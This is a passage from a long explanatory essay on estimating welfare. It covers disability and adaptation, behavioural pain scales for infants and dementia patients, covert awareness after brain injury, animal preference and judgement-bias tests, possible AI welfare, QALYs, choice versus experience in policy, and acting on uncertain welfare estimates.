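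Another argument is that if disability were neutral, it would be hard to explain why making somebody disabled is wrong, as people commonly believe. Barnes answers that disabling someone without consent interferes in their life, that they may dislike being disabled, and that learning to live with a new disability is hard even if the life that follows is good. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that causing disability seems wrong even when none of these reasons applies. Barnes suspects that it seems wrong in those cases only to people who already believe disability is bad.

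Hiller's review is harder for defenders of disabled people's testimony to set aside, because it relies on that testimony. If we believe disabled people when they say their lives are good, we should also believe them when they rate their lives somewhat lower on average than other people rate theirs. Hiller argues that discrimination doesn't explain all of the difference. If we trust disabled people's reports, they count against both the bleak view many outsiders hold and the claim that disability makes no difference to welfare on average.

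### Contentment and what people are owed

The strongest reply to Barnes is that a disabled person may be right about how happy she is, but her happiness doesn't settle what others owe her. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair lives in a town where the cinema and library have steps and no ramps. After ten years he has stopped wanting to go to either, and he is as happy as his neighbours. The town should still build the ramps, because if help depended on being unhappy, those who coped best with being excluded would be entitled to the least.

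Barnes can accept all of this. Disability activists have long demanded ramps while insisting that their lives are good. Some political philosophers think governments should focus on people's opportunities rather than their overall welfare. On that view, the man's contentment is good evidence about his welfare but has little bearing on whether the town has treated him fairly.

People who rate their lives highly can also have wishes they know are unmet. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (Ijezie, Healy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 studies and found that adults with Down syndrome rated their quality of life higher than relatives and carers rated it for them, yet most also wanted more independence, relationships and a larger part in their communities. An official who saw only their ratings might conclude that they needed nothing.

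An objective list theorist may go further and say that the man in the wheelchair has lower welfare than he thinks, because he is missing out on films and books. But outsiders can make mistakes when they write such lists. Nussbaum's early lists of what a flourishing life requires included the use of all five senses, so no blind or deaf person could flourish. From about 2000 she broadened this to being able to use the senses, partly because many disabled people were plainly flourishing.

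### Has adaptation restored welfare or hidden its loss?

People who become disabled adapt by learning new skills, changing their goals, comparing themselves with different people, and getting used to sensations that were once unpleasant. Whether adapting restores their welfare depends partly on what welfare is.

Suppose a violinist loses the use of her left hand. She might take up conducting and come to love it, or she might decide that music had never mattered much to her. If she ends up feeling as good as before, a hedonist will say she has recovered her welfare either way. A desire theorist who counts only her present desires will agree, provided she gets what she now wants. One who counts only the desires she would have if fully informed may doubt that she has recovered in the second case. An objective list theorist will say that conducting restores music and achievement to her life,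 but that losing interest in music restores only her contentment.

If a disabled woman says her life is going well, the best way to check how it feels is to ask about her mood at random moments. If those ratings are low but her overall judgement is high, adaptation has probably changed how she talks or thinks about her life more than how it feels. The dialysis patients showed no such gap. Rankings can help detect whether she now uses the scale differently, and learning how she spends her days will show whether she has replaced what she lost or only stopped mentioning it.

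Her choices can also provide evidence. If surgeons could restore her hand and she returned to the violin at once, she had probably not stopped caring about it. But she might refuse the surgery because she doesn't want to disrupt the new life she has built, or accept it because she overestimates how much happier it would make her.

Transplants are a real example of a lost ability returning. People with type 1 diabetes and kidney failure rated their quality of life at 5.23 on average before receiving a new pancreas and kidney, and at 7 after a successful operation. By their own ratings, they had not adapted completely to being ill. But when they looked back, they rated their earlier lives even lower, at 3.27 five months after the transplant and 3.05 after eighteen months. They may have got so used to being ill that they rated their lives too highly at the time, or their old lives may only have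 seemed worse in comparison with their new ones. Mood ratings collected at random moments before the operation would help separate these explanations because later memories couldn't alter them, though patients might still have used the scale differently when they were ill.

A disabled person who has fully regained her welfare may still find it harder to keep. A blind woman may get as much from music as other people get from music and painting together. If she then loses her hearing, she has fewer ways than a sighted person to replace what music gave her. Wasserman and Asch, among others, count this vulnerability as a real disadvantage of some disabilities, although it may never lower her welfare.

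## How is welfare estimated when the subject cannot report it?

Newborns, people with advanced dementia and hens can't rate their pain from 0 to 10. If they feel anything, their welfare still has some level W, and an estimate of it can be too high or too low, but nobody can check the estimate against the subject's own answer. Researchers usually start with people who can answer. If people who say they are in pain tend to grimace, a grimace is evidence of pain in someone who can't speak. This inference relies on Harsanyi's presumption that beings who are alike in other ways feel alike, so the evidence gets weaker as the subject becomes less like the people who could answer.

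A doctor may misjudge how much pain a patient who can talk is in, but an observer of an unresponsive patient or an insect may also be wrong about whether the subject feels anything at all.

### Scoring pain from behaviour

Hospitals often use the FLACC scale to assess pain in young children. A nurse gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the child's face, legs, activity, crying and consolability, and adds them up. *Validity and reliability testing of the Toddler and Infant (TANDI)* gives the usual reading of the total: 1 to 3 is mild discomfort or pain, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 to 10 is severe. Adults also rate their own pain out of 10, but the FLACC total summarises what a nurse saw rather than the patient's own judgement of how much it hurts.

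To validate such a scale, researchers check whether two observers give the same child the same score, and whether the scores agree with other scales. Arabiat, Mörelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pain assessment tools for use in infants*, found 36 scales for infants and concluded that none had good enough evidence to serve as the standard. Observers can agree on a high score even when the baby is not in pain, because babies also cry when they are hungry or frightened. A high score may therefore reflect real distress that a painkiller would not relieve.

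Behavioral pain scales for infants may underestimate long-lasting pain. Researchers have mostly validated them on short-term pain, such as pain from an injection. Infants in chronic pain may become withdrawn and expressionless, so a scale that counts crying and kicking could give its lowest scores to some of the babies who have suffered longest.

Nurses often give newborns a few drops of sugar solution before a blood test, which makes sugar a good way to check what pain scores mean. *Improving the treatment of infant pain* describes a review of 74 studies, covering more than 7,000 infants, which suggests that sugar works for short procedures. But in 2010 Rebeccah Slater and colleagues in London also measured babies' brain responses. They randomly gave 59 newborns either sugar solution or water two minutes before a heel prick that the babies needed anyway. Sugar lowered the babies' pain scores,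 and 35% of those who had it didn't change their expression at all, compared with none of those who had water. But it made no clear difference to the brain's response to the prick, or to the reflex that pulls the foot away. The researchers concluded that the lower scores "should not be interpreted as pain relief", as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Oral sucrose might not provide effective analgesia in newborn infants*.

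*Trial of Repeated Analgesia with Kangaroo Mother Care (TRAKC Trial)* offers a different explanation. The recorded brain activity came from an area that registers how strong a pain is, while how unpleasant it is depends more on areas further forward. Sugar may have made the pain less unpleasant without making it weaker. If so, it did improve the babies' welfare, and their calmer faces were better evidence of this than the brain activity. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know which sign tracks unpleasantness in newborns, who cannot report it.

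### Pain in advanced dementia

Scales for people with dementia have a similar problem. *Pain in elderly people with severe dementia* reviewed 12 of them and found that researchers had checked most of them against pain ratings by proxies, usually nurses. If nurses underrate pain in these patients, as they tend to in patients who can speak, a scale designed to match their ratings will underrate it too, and its agreement with the nurses will make it seem accurate.

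It is better to test a pain scale on people who can still report their pain. *Low back pain in older adults* describes one such scale, on which nursing assistants record behaviour such as grimacing, groaning and rubbing while helping residents with tasks like bathing. The scores correlated at 0.68 with residents' own reports of pain. Using the scale for people who can no longer speak assumes that pain still produces the same behaviour as the disease progresses, which nobody can check directly.

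The reliability of pain scores also depends on whether the resident is moving. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* mentions a study of PAINAD, a widely used pain scale, in which observers agreed well when residents were moving (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly when they were at rest (0.24). A nurse who observes a resident at rest may therefore learn little about his pain.

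### Awareness without movement

Some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes but never respond, and doctors used to assume they felt nothing. In 2006 researchers repeatedly asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then relax. Each time, a scanner showed activity in the same brain areas as in healthy people doing the task. She had evidently understood the instructions and chosen to follow them. Doctors call this condition *cognitive motor dissociation*.

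Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, used brain scans, scalp electrodes or both to test 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands. They found brain activity in response to commands in 60 of them (25%). The figure for all such patients could be quite different, because the researchers did not choose a random sample and the rate varied from 2% to 45% between hospitals.

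A negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who *did* visibly respond to commands, and only 38% of them passed. Suppose doctors think there is a 40% chance that an unresponsive patient can understand them. If the test misses 62% of such patients and never passes anyone else, a negative result lowers the chance only to 29%:

(0.4 × 0.62) / (0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6) ≈ 0.29

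The tasks require minutes of steady attention and an understanding of language. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that patients whose injury had damaged their understanding of speech were four times less likely to show the brain response, even though all the patients could follow or copy commands at the bedside. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026) describes a patient who failed a similar test but later recovered and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

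A few patients have used the method to answer questions, by imagining one activity for "yes" and another for "no". Graham describes a man whom doctors had thought unaware for 12 years. The man correctly gave his own name and the name of a care worker he had met only since his injury. He also answered that he was not in pain and still enjoyed watching hockey on television. The researchers couldn't check his answer about pain, but his correct answers to the other questions are a good reason to believe it.

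This is still much more limited than an ordinary conversation about how someone feels. Patients can usually answer only yes or no, they tire quickly, and scanners are too scarce for daily use. Hawkins expects that few patients will be able to make medical decisions this way. Nobody has yet measured these patients' welfare the way Riis and colleagues measured the mood of people on dialysis.

Graham compares covertly aware patients with people who have locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes. People with locked-in syndrome can answer surveys by eye movement, and 72% of 65 respondents said they were happy, though 58% said they wouldn't want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. Graham argues that anyone who claims that covertly aware patients would be better off dead has to prove it, and that nobody has. The comparison supports that conclusion, but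 it is weak evidence that covertly aware patients are happy, because people with locked-in syndrome can ask for a blanket or talk to their children, while most covertly aware patients can't tell anyone what is wrong.

Hawkins recommends treating every unresponsive patient as conscious, whatever the scan shows, and strongly considering pain relief for all of them. Leaving a conscious person in untreated pain is terrible, while talking kindly to someone who can't hear does little harm. Painkillers are less clearly harmless, because they can make a patient drowsy when doctors are trying to keep her alert enough to recover.

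### What animals will work for

Animals can't answer even yes-or-no questions, but researchers can give them choices. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, researchers first identified the nesting materials ducks liked most and least. They then gave each duck a nest of each kind. The door to the worse nest always opened freely, but the researchers made the door to the better one heavier every four nights, in steps of 20% of the duck's body weight, up to 120%. A duck failed at a given weight if she did not get through on three of the four nights.

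How hard an animal will work for something helps to show whether it is a need or a luxury. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that animals keep working for a necessity as the effort required rises, but soon give up on a luxury. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that the test can mislead if the cage is so dull that the animal enjoys the work itself.

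Even a perfect test of this kind measures decision utility. The example of the amnesiac with two toasters showed that choices can fail to match feelings, and an animal might push hard to reach something that does little for it. One way to check is to take that thing away and see whether the animal suffers for it. In *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a report on fur farming for the European Food Safety Authority, Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025) count a behaviour as a need only if an animal that can't perform it becomes worse off in some other way.

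Physical signs are of limited use as such a check because they tend to show how strongly an animal is reacting, not whether the experience is good or bad. Nematipour, Bračić and Krohs (2022) point out in *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science* that stress hormones rise both when an animal is afraid and when it expects a treat. Heart rate can change without any emotion.

### From a rat's choice to a rat's mood

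The *judgement-bias test* is an attempt to find out whether an animal feels good or bad. Suppose rats learn that after a low tone they should go left for a large reward, and after a high tone they should go right for a small one. Half of them then live in unpredictable conditions, which rats find stressful. Now the experimenter plays a tone halfway between the two. The rats in ordinary cages go left 60% of the time and the stressed rats only 40% (the numbers are invented). To conclude that the stressed rats feel worse, we have to take three steps:

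1. The stressed rats go left less often because they are less inclined to *expect* the large reward. But they may simply be less hungry, or they may have learned faster that the middle tone brings no reward.
2. They expect less because they are in a worse *mood*. But some stressful events have made animals more optimistic, so the link is not reliable in every experiment.
3. The mood is something they *feel*. The test itself contains no evidence for this step. Nematipour and colleagues explicitly use "emotional state" in a sense that doesn't imply conscious experience.

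There is fairly good evidence for the second step. According to *Environmental complexity positively impacts affective states of broiler chickens*, an analysis of 71 studies on 22 species found that animals in better states responded more optimistically. Researchers have also given animals drugs that change people's moods. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* combined 20 such papers and found no significant effect when it gave equal weight to responses to all cues, including those the animals had been trained on. The drugs shifted responses to the ambiguous cues, but by amounts that varied greatly between drugs and laboratories.

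The argument for the third step starts from the finding that people who say they feel bad also judge ambiguous events more pessimistically, as *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* explains. It makes evolutionary sense for an animal that has recently been hurt to expect more harm, so other species probably have the same mechanism. If a rat's brain responds to bad treatment much as ours does, and changes the rat's judgement in the same way, the simplest assumption is that the treatment also feels bad to the rat.

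A sceptic can accept the premises of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because caution after harm is useful whether or not the animal feels anything. Even a short computer program could lower its estimate of future rewards after each punishment. Researchers have also found judgement bias in bumblebees, so either bumblebees feel moods or the test can give a positive result without any feeling. Inferring feeling from judgement bias is therefore much safer for rats, which share much of our brain anatomy and respond to pain in many of the ways we do, than for insects.

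If we do take the step, we learn which group of rats feels worse. This is only relative accuracy, because both groups might be miserable or both content.

### Comparing one species with another

Deciding whether to spend money on hens or on people requires comparing welfare across species, not just among rats. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate each species' *welfare range*, the difference between the best and the worst its members can feel. Its researchers assumed hedonism and looked for evidence of dozens of traits that might matter, such as whether an animal learns from pain. They then combined the evidence in several ways, allowing for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

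In their 2023 estimates, the middle figure for a chicken's welfare range was about a third of a human's, but plausible values ran from 0.002 to 0.87 times a human's. If better housing moves a hen up by a tenth of her range, that is worth as much as moving a person up by a thirtieth of theirs on the middle figure, one five-thousandth on the lowest, and about a twelfth on the highest.

The list of traits is also open to dispute, because an animal with more of them may be cleverer without feeling more intensely. Nobody can check the estimates even roughly, since there is no accepted way to compare the welfare ranges of two people. But anyone who refuses to estimate still has to choose between helping hens and helping people, and so relies on an unstated ratio.

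### AI systems

Unlike infants and animals, chatbots can easily produce reports about themselves. But developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. A chatbot could therefore produce a convincing account of suffering whether or not it felt anything, and further training can make it more likely to claim feelings or to deny them. If a system would write "I am suffering" equally often whether or not it was suffering, the sentence is no evidence that it suffers. People also learn the words for pain from others, but babies cry long before they learn them, and we have other good reasons to think that people feel pain.

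Some developers have begun to assess their models' welfare anyway. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, note that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published such assessments. Its 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 included something like an animal preference test, which recorded the tasks the model chose when it could opt out. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks. But Anthropic also trains its models to refuse such tasks, so the choices have some of the same weakness as the statements, and inferring feeling from preference is at least as uncertain as it is for ducks.

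In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", meaning computer systems that can have experiences. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. The sample probably overrepresented people who take the idea seriously. Respondents disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds would be good or bad overall, but they broadly expected the public to underestimate how much welfare such minds could have.

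## Should policy follow choices, predictions or experience?

A government that wants to improve people's lives has to decide what counts as an improvement. It could give people what they choose, what they would choose if they knew more about their options, or what makes them feel best once they have it. These standards can lead to different policies because people mispredict and misremember their feelings, and sometimes care about something else more than feeling good.

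The best argument for following choices is that people have authority over their own lives. Their choices can also reflect anything they care about, such as a promise or their children's future, whether or not it affects their mood. Choosing also usually means giving something up. Someone who pays £50 for a concert ticket can't spend that money on anything else, whereas people can tell a researcher they feel happy without giving up anything. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues report in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (2017) that economists criticise measures of momentary feeling for this reason.

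Informed predictions keep much of this authority and correct for ignorance. A person who has heard how an operation turned out for others can weigh everything that matters to her before she decides, and she can still refuse it. Governments also must choose policies before anyone has lived with the results, so they need predictions of some kind.

Measuring experience avoids errors of forecasting and memory because people rate what they feel at the time. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, argue that economists are unlikely to learn much from people's preferences about how different experiences feel. If a government wants to know how bad it is to live with a disease, the people who have it seem the obvious ones to ask.

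### What a year of health is worth

Health services have limited budgets, so they must compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. Many do this with the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, which gives each state of health a value. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) describes the scale as running from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Multiplying the value by the number of years spent in that state gives the QALYs, so two years at 0.5 count as much as one year in full health.

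The values usually come from hypothetical choices. In a *time trade-off*, a researcher asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition. Someone who answers "six" values the condition at 0.6. In a *standard gamble*, the researcher describes a treatment that will either restore full health or kill the patient. Someone who would accept it only if the chance of success were at least 60% also values the condition at 0.6.

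Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients with the condition value it at 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 QALYs using the public's value and 0.2 × 10 = 2 using the patients' value. The table compares the cure with keeping a patient alive for ten years without curing the condition.

| | Public's value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Curing one patient | 4 | 2 |
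| Keeping one patient alive | 6 | 8 |
| Curing 100 patients | 400 | 200 |
| Keeping 50 patients alive | 300 | 400 |

If the two programmes in the bottom rows cost the same, a health service that uses the public's value will pay for the cure, and one that uses the patients' value will pay to save the lives. Patients who say they are doing well therefore make a cure for their condition look less worthwhile. But using the public's value also disadvantages patients, because saving someone who would then live ten years in full health counts as 10 QALYs, while saving someone with the condition counts as only 6. Using the patients' value narrows that gap but doesn't close it.

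### Patients' values and the public's

Most health agencies use the public's values. When Brazier and colleagues reviewed national guidelines in 2017, Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom preferred values from members of the public imagining an illness. Sweden preferred values from people who had the illness. Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted patients' values for their own health.

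The usual argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the service. In 1996 an American expert panel also argued, on grounds of fairness, that spending should follow the judgements of people who don't know which illnesses they will get, because they have no reason to favour one group of patients over another. But members of the public know something about their own situation, and this seems to affect their answers. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happy lives and physically healthy ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones.

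Patients usually value their own condition more highly than the public does. In the dialysis study, patients rated it 0.56 and healthy people 0.39, so ten more years of life on dialysis would be worth 5.6 QALYs by patients' values and 3.9 by healthy people's. The size of the gap varies with the illness, and for mental illness it may reverse. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of about 3,400 patients' ratings of their own health with about 3,000 ratings of imagined states by the public. Anxiety and depression lowered patients' ratings more than the public's, while pain and difficulty walking lowered them less. Among more than 45,000 Swedes who valued their own health, anxiety and depression had the largest effect of any problem. A health service that switched to patients' values might therefore spend more on treating depression and less on helping people walk.

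In *QALYs versus Experience*, Kahneman (2008) attributes some of the public's answers to fear. Kahneman thinks that when a researcher asks a sighted person to value blindness, she reports how afraid she is of going blind. The question also encourages focalism by drawing her attention to blindness. He describes paraplegia as "a part-time situation" because a man with paraplegia isn't thinking about his legs while he is laughing at a joke or enjoying a meal.

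However, patients' values aren't measurements of experience either. In a time trade-off, a patient has to imagine full health, which she may not have had for many years, and dying in ten years. *Thinking about it*, based on 1,173 surveys in the United States, links people's answers to the frequency and intensity of their negative thoughts about their health. People are often willing to give up a good deal of life expectancy to get rid of conditions they seem largely used to. They may exaggerate how much a condition affects them because the researcher has just drawn their attention to it, or they may want to be healthy for reasons that have little to do with their mood.

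Samples of patients may also leave out the worst off. Some people are too ill or too unhappy to answer difficult questions about their own death, and researchers have ethical reasons not to ask dying people such questions. About 40% of the Swedish respondents reported no health problems, so the values for severe illness depend on far fewer people.

Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which members of the public value illnesses after learning what living with them is like. In one study, people listened to recordings of patients with rheumatoid arthritis explaining how they had adapted, and then gave life with the disease a higher value. Discussion alone may not be enough. A panel of 15 people discussed 41 states of health without hearing about adaptation or patients' own values, and their answers did not change significantly. People who hear from patients may just be repeating what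 they have heard, so it is difficult to prove that they are better informed. Researchers could check by comparing the predictions people make after hearing from patients with patients' mood ratings, as Riis and colleagues did with healthy people's guesses about dialysis.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

If people chose less happiness only by mistake, better information would correct their choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people try to maximise their happiness at all. They gave 2,699 Americans pairs of imaginary options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The rest answered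 only one of these two questions.

When people were asked both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, their answers matched 83% of the time on average. The answers matched least often for important decisions. When students chose between an apple and an orange, 5% of those who expected a difference picked the fruit they thought would make them less happy. When they chose between following a passion and taking a more practical career, 35% chose the practical career although they expected following their passion to make them happier, and 3% chose their passion although they expected the practical career to make them happier.

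Many of these disagreements were lopsided, whereas random mistakes would tend to go in both directions. In a nationally representative sample, 7% chose the better-paid job while expecting to be happier with more sleep, and 1% did the reverse. In all seven scenarios where one option meant more money, people favoured the money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Among the students, their own happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped explain them. When asked about any such disagreements in their own answers, only 7% of students said they had been mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them.

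Asking one person both questions may have exaggerated the disagreement by drawing attention to the contrast. When Benjamin and colleagues put the questions to different people, the average difference between the answers fell by about a third. The choices were also all hypothetical, but the researchers later studied a real one, medical students' choice of residency (their hospital training after medical school). *Happiness Isn't Everything*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about that work, reports that people often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for something else they value.

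The 83% figure also doesn't measure how often people choose what will actually make them happiest. If someone wrongly expects to love a job and takes it, her choice still matches her prediction. The study does show that some people choose options they expect to make them less happy, so a government can't treat every choice that lowers happiness as an error.

### When choices are a poor guide

Other choices are harder to defend. Most students in the cold-water experiment chose the more painful trial because they misremembered it as the milder one. Respecting that choice would have given them more of the pain they were trying to avoid.

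People may also want different things depending on their circumstances when they choose. Kahneman describes a 2006 study of people with a colostomy, people whose colostomy had been reversed, and healthy people. All three groups reported similar moods. But in a time trade-off, the former patients marked down life with a colostomy by twice as much as the current patients. Both groups knew from experience what a colostomy was like, so simple ignorance can't explain the difference, although the former patients may have remembered it as worse than it was.

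Kahneman sees the same pattern in choices about money. Suppose a woman can have either £2 million for certain or an equal chance of ending up with £1 million or £3 million. If she has £1 million now, she will probably take the certain £2 million, which is a gain. If she has £3 million, the same £2 million is a loss, and she is more likely to gamble. The outcomes are the same in both cases, so an official who wants to follow her preferences has to decide which starting point counts.

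People also have feelings about the act of choosing. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money. When the decision is hers, she feels responsible and splits it equally. An official who copied her choice would also split the money, even though Norma would rather receive it all. The paper proposes asking people what state of mind each option would produce, then using their choices to find out which states of mind they prefer.

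The economist Robert Sugden accepts that preferences are often inconsistent but doesn't conclude that officials should look for something better to maximise. He thinks people benefit from the opportunity to get what they want and are willing to pay for, even if they want something different tomorrow. A woman who buys a red coat on Monday and wishes on Tuesday that she had bought a blue one has still had that opportunity. *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis* (Sugden 2005) applies a related idea to public projects. If the value people put on a project depends on how a researcher asks them to imagine paying for it, Sugden recommends using the method closest to an ordinary market.

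Evidence of mistakes doesn't refute this view, because Sugden never claims that people choose what is best for them. But the view is less useful when people can't choose for themselves. An unconscious patient can't buy treatment, and no patient can choose how a health service divides its budget. Opportunity is also worth less to someone who misunderstands the options, as the cold-water students did. Companies that treat every click as a sign of what people want face a similar objection.

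### The experience machine and the right to refuse

Experience has its own problems as a standard for policy. Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter his experience machine, because they want to be a certain kind of person and actually do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Suppose a government had enough machines for everyone, and every user reported great happiness. If measured experience were its only standard, the government would have reason to connect people by force. It could dismiss their refusals as forecasting errors, since they would be happy once connected.

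A defender of the experience standard can reply that people refuse because they don't trust the machine or are afraid of anything so strange. Kahneman's account of fear in health surveys makes this plausible. But in a small follow-up that involved no strange technology, Benjamin and colleagues asked students whether they would rather live in a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Some chose the world with these freedoms although they expected to be happier without them, and significantly fewer did the opposite. An official who took the freedoms away to raise average happiness would ignore what these students said they cared about.

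These objections count against using experience as the only standard, but it can still guide the choice of an anaesthetic, because hardly anyone has a reason to prefer more pain. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) proposes two conditions for judging an episode by its experienced utility. The measurements must capture every relevant part of how the episode feels, and its value must not depend on what else happens in the person's life. A short medical procedure may come close to meeting both conditions, but a career doesn't, because what someone does at 25 changes what she can do and feel at 50.

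It also matters how officials use the measurements. A health service has to divide its budget somehow, so using patients' mood ratings to decide how much to spend on depression doesn't override anyone's decision about their own body. Forcing a colostomy on a woman who had refused one, on the grounds that most patients adapt, would override hers. Doctors can tell her how other patients feel and let her decide, which applies the standard of informed prediction to one person.

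There are good reasons to stop there even if her welfare is all that matters. The average patient's mood is only an estimate of how she would feel, and she may know why she would be an exception. Officials may also have interests of their own, such as saving money.

### Using more than one measure

Kahneman once believed that well-being should be measured by adding up momentary feelings over time. He thought that someone with the full record of an experience could judge it better than the person who had lived through it. By the time of his lecture he had replaced this view with what he called a hybrid model, which counts both how people feel from day to day and how satisfied they are with their lives. The two correlate at only about 0.4, or perhaps 0.6 after allowing for measurement error, so neither can substitute for the other.

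Measured experience can still show where suffering is concentrated. Kahneman and his colleagues counted time as unpleasant when a person's strongest negative feeling was stronger than their strongest positive one. American women spent about 18% of their time this way. The tenth of people who suffered most accounted for nearly 40% of the unpleasant time. Kahneman concluded that a government trying to reduce suffering should probably start with mental illness and chronic pain, which people find hard to adapt to because they can't stop attending to them. Abolishing commuting would lower the 18% by only about 1.5 percentage points.

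QALYs, like sums of momentary feelings, ignore the order of events. A patient whose health rises from 0.4 to 0.8 over ten years gets the same number of QALYs as one whose health falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at the same rate. *Distinguishing between experienced utility and remembered utility* argues that policymakers should sometimes consider people's preferences about order.

Kahneman would give officials several measures and leave the trade-offs to them. Brazier and colleagues worry that using two sets of health values would lead to inconsistent decisions, which a health service would struggle to defend in court, and they prefer a single set from an informed public. A single set makes decisions more consistent, but the choice of set can determine who gets treated. In the example above, officials would choose to cure 100 people if they used the public's value, and to save 50 lives if they used the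 patients' value. Reporting both results would at least show officials that the decision depends on whose judgement they use.

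## How should one act on an estimate of welfare that may be wrong?

Someone who follows the best available estimate of welfare may still get a bad result. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has acted rightly.

### The doctor and the three drugs

*Objectivists* hold that the right act is the one that would in fact have the best outcome. *Prospectivists* hold that it is the one that is best on the evidence, usually the one with the highest expected value. Much of their recent debate concerns a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson (quoted in full in Mason 2013, *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*). A doctor called Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

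Holly Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, discusses a version with numbers. The table uses Jackson's letters for the drugs.

| | If B is the cure (50%) | If C is the cure (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe A. But she knows that one of B and C would do more for John, so objectivism implies that prescribing A is wrong. If she instead chose the drug most likely to have the best outcome, she would have to pick B or C, with an even chance of killing him.

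Some objectivists accept this implication. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insists that the right act is the one that would actually be best. Another objectivist, Peter Graham, tries to explain why Jill should still choose A. He argues that some wrongs are much worse than others, so a conscientious doctor will commit the slight wrong of leaving John partly cured to avoid risking the grave wrong of killing him. Graham thinks that when we say Jill "ought" to prescribe A, we mean only that it would be rational given her goals. In the same sense, the devil "ought" to cause a plague instead of an earthquake if the plague would bring more suffering.

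Holly Smith objects that Jill ought to prescribe A even if she doesn't care about acting morally. Graham later answers that we have in mind the goals Jill ideally should have, which are those of a conscientious person. Smith replies that there are many ideals, including financial and athletic ones, so Graham has to specify the moral ideal, which makes the "ought" a moral one. She prefers a moral theory with two levels. The upper level states which acts are objectively right, and the lower level contains rules, such as "maximise expected value", for people who can't tell which acts those are.

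Prospectivism is open to a version of Jackson's objection. He argued that the best outcome can't guide someone who doesn't know which act will produce it, and expected value likewise can't guide someone who doesn't know the probabilities. Feldman argues that utilitarians who switch to expected value still have no good answer to the charge that their theory is impractical. Mason defends prospectivism but agrees that it doesn't always guide people. She judges an act by what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, and allows that maximising expected value may sometimes be the wrong policy, for example when the risks fall mostly on one person.

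Objectivism also requires facts about what would have happened if Jill had acted differently. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek calls the foundations of objective consequentialism "highly dubious". Two of the three ways he considers to save the theory use probabilities, which would move it closer to prospectivism.

The dispute makes little difference to what Jill should do, since Graham and the prospectivists both want her to prescribe A, but it matters more to what people say afterwards. Suppose Jill learns that John's blood type made B the cure. Mason points out that Jill can naturally say B would have been the right drug, because she wants to do better next time, while John can say she was right to give him A, because he is judging how she handled the risk. Before the choice, Jill has only the evidence to go on, so she has good reason to choose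 by expected welfare, though her estimate of it can also be wrong.

### Which errors change the choice

If someone chooses the option with the highest estimated welfare, errors affect her choice only when they change which option ranks first. A patient who overestimates her welfare under every treatment by two points will choose the same treatment she would have chosen without the error. She may choose badly if she overestimates it more for some treatments than for others.

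Suppose a person is choosing between two options. Option A would give her a welfare of 6, and she estimates 6.5. Option B would give her 5, and she estimates 7. She chooses B and loses one point of welfare, because she overestimates B by 2 points and A by only 0.5.

We can work out the most that such errors could cost her. Let W be an option's true welfare and E the estimate of it, as before. Call the option with the highest W "best" and the one with the highest E "chosen". Then

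W(best) − W(chosen) = [W(best) − E(best)] + [E(best) − E(chosen)] + [E(chosen) − W(chosen)]

This is always true, because the E terms on the right cancel out. The middle bracket can't be positive, since no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. Leaving it out gives an upper limit:

welfare lost ≤ underestimate of the best option + overestimate of the chosen option

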